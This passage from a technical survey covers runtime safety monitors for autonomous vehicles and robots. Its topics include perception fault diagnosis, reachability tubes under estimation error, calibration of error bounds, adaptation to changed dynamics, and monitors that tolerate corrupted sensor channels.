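Aslam and colleagues also warn that redundancy alone does not show which source is right. If a camera reports a clear road and a lidar reports an obstacle, the disagreement shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, treat this as a diagnosis problem. Their program tests whether the outputs of perception modules are consistent with each other and, in its simplest version, looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the results. If a radar also reports the obstacle, the program would identify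 the camera as faulty, because a clear road would require faults in both the lidar and the radar.

This reasoning goes wrong when two modules share a fault, because the smallest explanation is then that the correct module is faulty. Antonante and colleagues show that the number of faults the program can reliably identify depends on the system's redundancy. They tested the method with Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator, where it typically took under 5 ms and could give enough warning to stop the car before an accident.

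### Estimation error inside the tube

Engineers can also include the estimation error when they compute the tube. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do this for a fixed controller that acts on an estimate x + e. The tube then comes from

min{ D_t V + min over e in E of ∇V·f(x, π(x + e)), l(x) − V } = 0

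The inner minimum is easy to find for TaxiNet's steering law because the turning rate always rises or falls steadily with each error, so the worst value of each error lies at one end of its range. The solver needs no images at this stage, and each tube took at most 2 s to compute on a graphics card.

Lin and colleagues chose E by measuring TaxiNet's errors on a set of simulated runway images and setting bounds that covered a given share of them. With a 20-second horizon, an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight ahead is safe for bounds that cover up to 99.68% of the errors, but not for bounds that cover 99.7%. The researchers then varied the two coefficients in the steering law and found other controllers that remain safe at 99.7%. When a controller responded too strongly to the cross-track estimate, the aircraft over-corrected and left the runway. Responding too strongly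 to the heading estimate let the aircraft drift off while it appeared aligned with the centreline.

Even with 99.68% coverage, about two of the 660 images in a 20-second run (at 33 images a second) would have errors outside the bounds. Those images may do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover a run that contains them.

The second test used a simulated lunar rover that tracks its position with a camera. In the dark, its possible position error grows by 0.1 m per second in each direction, and its possible heading error by 0.02 radians per second. Switching on the headlights resets both errors to zero but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover can drive in the dark from each state before it might enter the tube computed for perfect estimates. The rover switched on its headlights just before that time ran out. This kept it safe when it started from states where it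 would otherwise have hit an obstacle.

Simulating 10,000 runs from each grid point with random errors missed many of the unsafe states, probably because independent errors tend to cancel out, as in the Markov chain model of TaxiNet.

These tubes contain true states, so a monitor that has only the estimate must still check every state that could have produced it, as in the earlier formula.

### Calibrating the error bound

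A designer can set the bound by conformal prediction, using measured errors instead of the failure detector's scores. If the designer measures 999 errors on images not used in training and sets the bound at the 990th smallest, a new error from the same source will fall within the bound with 99% probability.

As with perception contracts, that probability applies to a single reading, not a whole run. If the errors are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one exceeds the bound during the 50 checks the monitor makes while the braking car stops. Using the largest error from each of 999 runs gives a bound for whole runs, but that bound is usually larger.

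Coverage can also be good on average but poor near the runway edges, where TaxiNet's errors are unusually large and the monitor has to decide whether to intervene. Separate bounds for different parts of the runway would be more accurate there, but the monitor would have to use the uncertain estimate to choose between them.

### Margins that change during operation

A fixed margin must cover the largest error the designer expects, so it is wider than necessary whenever the estimate is good. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* instead adjusts the margin to the estimator's current uncertainty. It assumes a Kalman filter or a similar estimator, which combines a model of the motion with noisy measurements and returns an estimate x̂ and a covariance matrix Σ. The covariance describes how large the errors are likely to be in each direction.

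The tube's state now consists of x̂ and Σ. For a car with a position and a heading, this means three estimates and six covariance entries, so the problem grows from three variables to nine. The signed distance becomes

l(x̂) − κ√λ

where λ is the largest variance of the position error in any direction and κ sets the level of caution. The equation treats each new measurement as a worst-case disturbance within limits that depend on Σ. The tube therefore allows for how the estimate may change in the future as well as for its present uncertainty.

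If the errors are Gaussian and Σ is correct, a positive value with κ = 3 means the vehicle is outside the failure set with at least 98.9% probability at that moment. The probability for a whole run may be lower. The assumption that Σ is correct is also strong for neural perception, because a network that mistakes a side marking for the centreline can output a small variance even when its position estimate is several metres off.

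The simulations used a drone flying past an obstacle and a car whose position estimate worsened as it drove away from a radio beacon. The measurement noise was deliberately large. Each figure comes from 2,000 runs, with κ = 3 where it applies.

| Filter | Drone, collisions | Car, collisions | Car, time steps with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.4% | 0% |
| Ordinary tube at the estimated state | 70.8% | 61.3% | 19% |
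| Ordinary tube, typical fixed margin | 0.2% | 0.15% | 29% |
| Ordinary tube, largest fixed margin | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Estimation-aware tube | 0% | 0% | 29% |

Ignoring the estimation error is clearly dangerous, but the case for using nine variables instead of a fixed margin is weaker. The typical margin allowed only four drone collisions and three car collisions in 2,000 runs each, and the car's filter intervened no more often. The estimation-aware filter did much better in a pursuit problem, allowing collisions in 0.1% to 2.5% of runs, compared with 4% to 11% for the fixed margins, but it intervened in 91% to 100% of the runs.

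The larger tubes also have to be computed with neural networks. In the pursuit problem, the network's tube could be compared with a grid solution for the simplest kind of covariance, and the network classified about 4% to 8.5% of the grid tube as safe. A designer would still have to correct the network's errors before relying on the stated probability.

### Bounds computed from each image

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) describes a filter that calculates a new error bound for every image. The filter assumes that each pixel value is within a stated amount of its correct value. A network verifier then bounds the estimates that TaxiNet could have returned for the correct image, and the filter widens this range by TaxiNet's known error on correct images to get a box that contains the true state. The filter accepts the proposed steering if it leads to a safe next state from every state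 in the box. Otherwise it chooses the steering that gives the best result from the worst state in the box.

In a simulated taxi run with disturbed images, the aircraft stayed on the runway only when the filter was used. At one point the box extended past the runway edge, and the filter turned the aircraft as sharply as possible towards the centreline. All 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the boxes stayed on the runway. Each step took about 0.032 s, within the control period of 0.1 s.

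The guarantee holds only if the bound on TaxiNet's error on undisturbed images is correct. It also requires a single control input and one direction of control that is safe for every state in the box. Near a runway edge, turning inward is correct whatever the aircraft's exact position, but in front of an obstacle, the vehicle may have to go left from some states in the box and right from others.

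*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) reports what happened when GUARDIAN was used for obstacle avoidance, where its assumptions do not hold. Some simulated vehicles collided, and many others stopped making progress because the filter did not steer them consistently to one side of the obstacle.

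Their alternative is cautious about only part of the safety condition. They write the condition for a control barrier function as

a(x) + b(x)u ≥ 0

where a(x) describes how the vehicle's existing motion affects safety and b(x)u describes the effect of the command. The new filter uses the lowest value of a anywhere in the box but takes b at the estimated state, so it can commit to one side. Afterwards, a quick calculation shows whether the chosen command satisfies the condition from every state in the box. If it does not, the command may still be safe, but there is no proof.

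The tests used a simulated drone with 12 state variables, with 1,000 runs for each filter and error level. With a standard filter, tripling the error level raised the share of unsafe runs from 0.1% to 17.7%. The new filter had no unsafe runs and took 2.3 ms per step. A filter that required the command to be safe from every state in the box also had none, but it took 45 ms per step and left the drone short of its goal in 2% to 3% of runs. A neural network trained to replace the new filter's worst-case calculation took 0.57 ms and had no unsafe runs either, though it comes with no guarantee.

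Rober and colleagues then tried the neural version on a four-legged robot, which underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%. They also shifted its sideways position estimate by 15 cm. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten trials with the neural filter and in seven of ten with a standard one. Ten trials per filter are too few to rule out chance, but the recorded paths show how the standard filter failed. In one collision, the sideways shift put the estimated position on the wrong side of an obstacle. In another, the robot had walked further than it estimated. The neural filter's error bound grew during the walk to cover both errors, but the researchers had to know about these errors to set the bound.

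### Controllers with memory

The tubes for TaxiNet assume that the command depends only on the current image. Many controllers also use earlier images, and the same state can then lead to different outcomes.

Suppose the learned controller brakes only after it has detected the wall in three consecutive images, taken 40 ms apart. The car is 13 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. If the current image is the third detection, the controller brakes at once and the car stops half a metre from the wall. If it is the first, braking starts 80 ms later, at 12.2 m, and the car hits the wall at about 1.5 m/s. The distance and speed are the same in both cases, so labelling that state either safe or unsafe is wrong in one of them.

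In operation, the vehicle would then fail from states that the tube marks as safe, and engineers might not be able to reproduce the failures by placing it in the same state. Recalibrating the alarm threshold would not address the cause. The remedy is to add the controller's memory to the state, here a counter with the values 0, 1 and 2.

Longer memories need more variables. If a smoothing filter averaged TaxiNet's two estimates over time, the state would grow from three variables to five. The designer could reuse the same images, but a grid as fine as the original would be impractical, as it was for the indoor robot. A recurrent network may store hundreds of numbers, far too many for a grid and probably too many for a reliable neural tube.

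An estimator with memory is easier to handle if a bound on its output is enough. In another GUARDIAN test, a network estimated position and speed from the last three sets of distance measurements. Rober and colleagues bounded the network's output over all possible errors in those measurements, and each step took only 4 ms.

Controllers that react to other road users pose a similar problem, because the outcome depends on where those road users are and how they respond. A designer can add their positions and speeds to the state or treat their behaviour as a worst-case disturbance. Adding them to the state quickly makes the tube too large to compute, and assuming worst-case behaviour caused most of the forward tube's false alarms in the SPARQ comparison.

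A monitor that uses only the fallback controller's reachable tube avoids much of this error because it does not have to predict what the learned controller will do.

### Changed conditions and unrealistic images

The designer's simulator covers a limited range of conditions. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish several kinds of change that a perception network may encounter in use. Sensor faults and bad weather degrade the image. Familiar objects may look different, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer encounters people in winter clothes. Other objects may belong to no category the network was trained to recognize. A backup sensor can help with a faulty camera, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that it does not solve the problem of detecting people in winter clothes.

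Some of these errors are easy to notice. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s cannot move 2 m sideways between consecutive images, so a monitor can reject an estimate that jumps that far. This test misses slow errors, such as the gradual drift in the four-legged robot's position estimate, where each change looked plausible.

A monitor can use driving conditions to judge when perception is likely to be wrong. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a program that groups images by conditions such as weather, type of road, time of day and contrast, and learns in which groups a perception network makes mistakes. The program produces readable rules, so an engineer can see that the network is reliable on, for example, a city street on a clear day. It can keep learning as new data arrive or after developers retrain the network.

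The strength of the evidence for each group depends on the group's size. If a network is wrong on 2% of 400 images in a group, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the true rate could be as high as 3.4%. In tests on driving data, the monitor of Salvi and colleagues increased safety more than other monitors did, without reducing the car's availability. The monitor can learn a rule for a condition only if it has examples of that condition and the car can measure it.

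Simulated images may also differ from real ones even in familiar weather. Engineers could detect this from larger or differently distributed errors on the real vehicle, but only if they have an independent record of its position. They could then recalibrate the failure detector's threshold on real images, but collecting unsafe ones means bringing a real aircraft close to the runway edge. Tubes that treat perception error as a disturbance are easier to update, because safe runs can supply much of the new error data and recomputing the TaxiNet tube takes seconds. Engineers would still lack real data from the edge, where the simulated errors were largest.

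Recalibration helps only if the new conditions last long enough to collect data. It also cannot recover lost information, though it restores the chosen alarm rate. If snow hides all the runway markings, a recalibrated detector may have to flag nearly every image.

### Changed dynamics

A worn brake, a heavier load or a wet road can change the vehicle's motion while every image and position estimate stays correct. During operation, a growing difference between the predicted and measured motion indicates such a change.

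A monitor can take too long to detect that the brakes are weaker than assumed. Suppose the fallback controller slows the car at 4.5 m/s² instead of the assumed 5 m/s². After t seconds, the car is 0.5t m/s faster than predicted. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the monitor may need a difference of 1 m/s between two readings to confirm a change. That takes 2 s, and the car was supposed to have stopped by then. The monitor therefore needs information about the brakes from earlier stops or from another source, such as a rain sensor.

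One remedy is a tube with an extra parameter. For the braking car, the designer includes the available deceleration a as another variable:

V_F(z, v, a) = z − v²/(2a)

The monitor then uses the lowest value of a that is consistent with its information. At 10 m/s, a deceleration of only 2.5 m/s² would move the edge of the fallback's tube out to 20 m. Each parameter adds a dimension to the computation, but the designer completes it before operation. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* cites earlier work that uses such tubes to update safety guarantees without solving the equation again. This method covers only the changes that the designer included.

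Online updating is more flexible. A vehicle with a simple model could use a fast solver such as Weekly and Bayen's to recompute its tube whenever its dynamics change. Other methods repair only the affected part of a value function. Neither approach helps if the vehicle is already inside the new tube. A car 10.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s can stop on a dry road, but if the road is wet and the monitor detects this only at that point, the car can no longer stop in time.

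### Deliberately corrupted inputs

Calibration assumes that future errors resemble past ones, but an adversary who tampers with the monitor's inputs can violate this assumption. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) establishes when a monitor can still decide correctly whether to switch under such tampering. The paper applies its theorem to mobile phone networks, but the theorem covers linear systems more generally.

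Suppose up to q measurement channels may return arbitrary values and the others are noise-free. The monitor should interrupt the learned controller only if the system has really left its permitted region. Provided the controller could reach the states in question, the monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the remaining measurements still determine the safety-relevant quantity no matter which 2q channels are removed.

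With three sensors measuring the same distance, a monitor can tolerate one corrupt sensor because the two correct ones agree and outnumber it. If there are only two sensors and they disagree, either could be corrupt. More computing power does not help, since the readings are the same in both cases.

The condition applies only to the quantities that determine safety. A monitor for the braking car needs distance and speed but not the car's position in its lane. In a simulated network of six cells, the monitor could tolerate one corrupt channel if it had to determine the full state, two if safety depended on a single cell, and three if safety depended on the total load.

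Trusted channels, which nobody can tamper with, help even more. Once they alone determine the safety-relevant quantity, all the other channels can be corrupt. In the same network, having three trusted channels raised the number of corrupt channels that could be tolerated from two to six, which was every untrusted channel.

If the condition fails, a monitor can still protect the system by considering every state consistent with the measurements and switching to the fallback when any of them is too close to danger. Al-Eryani shows that this preserves safety when there is no noise, but false readings can trigger the fallback unnecessarily. With noise, the guarantee also becomes probabilistic. A monitor whose only input is one camera cannot meet the condition if that camera may be corrupt, because removing it leaves no measurements.
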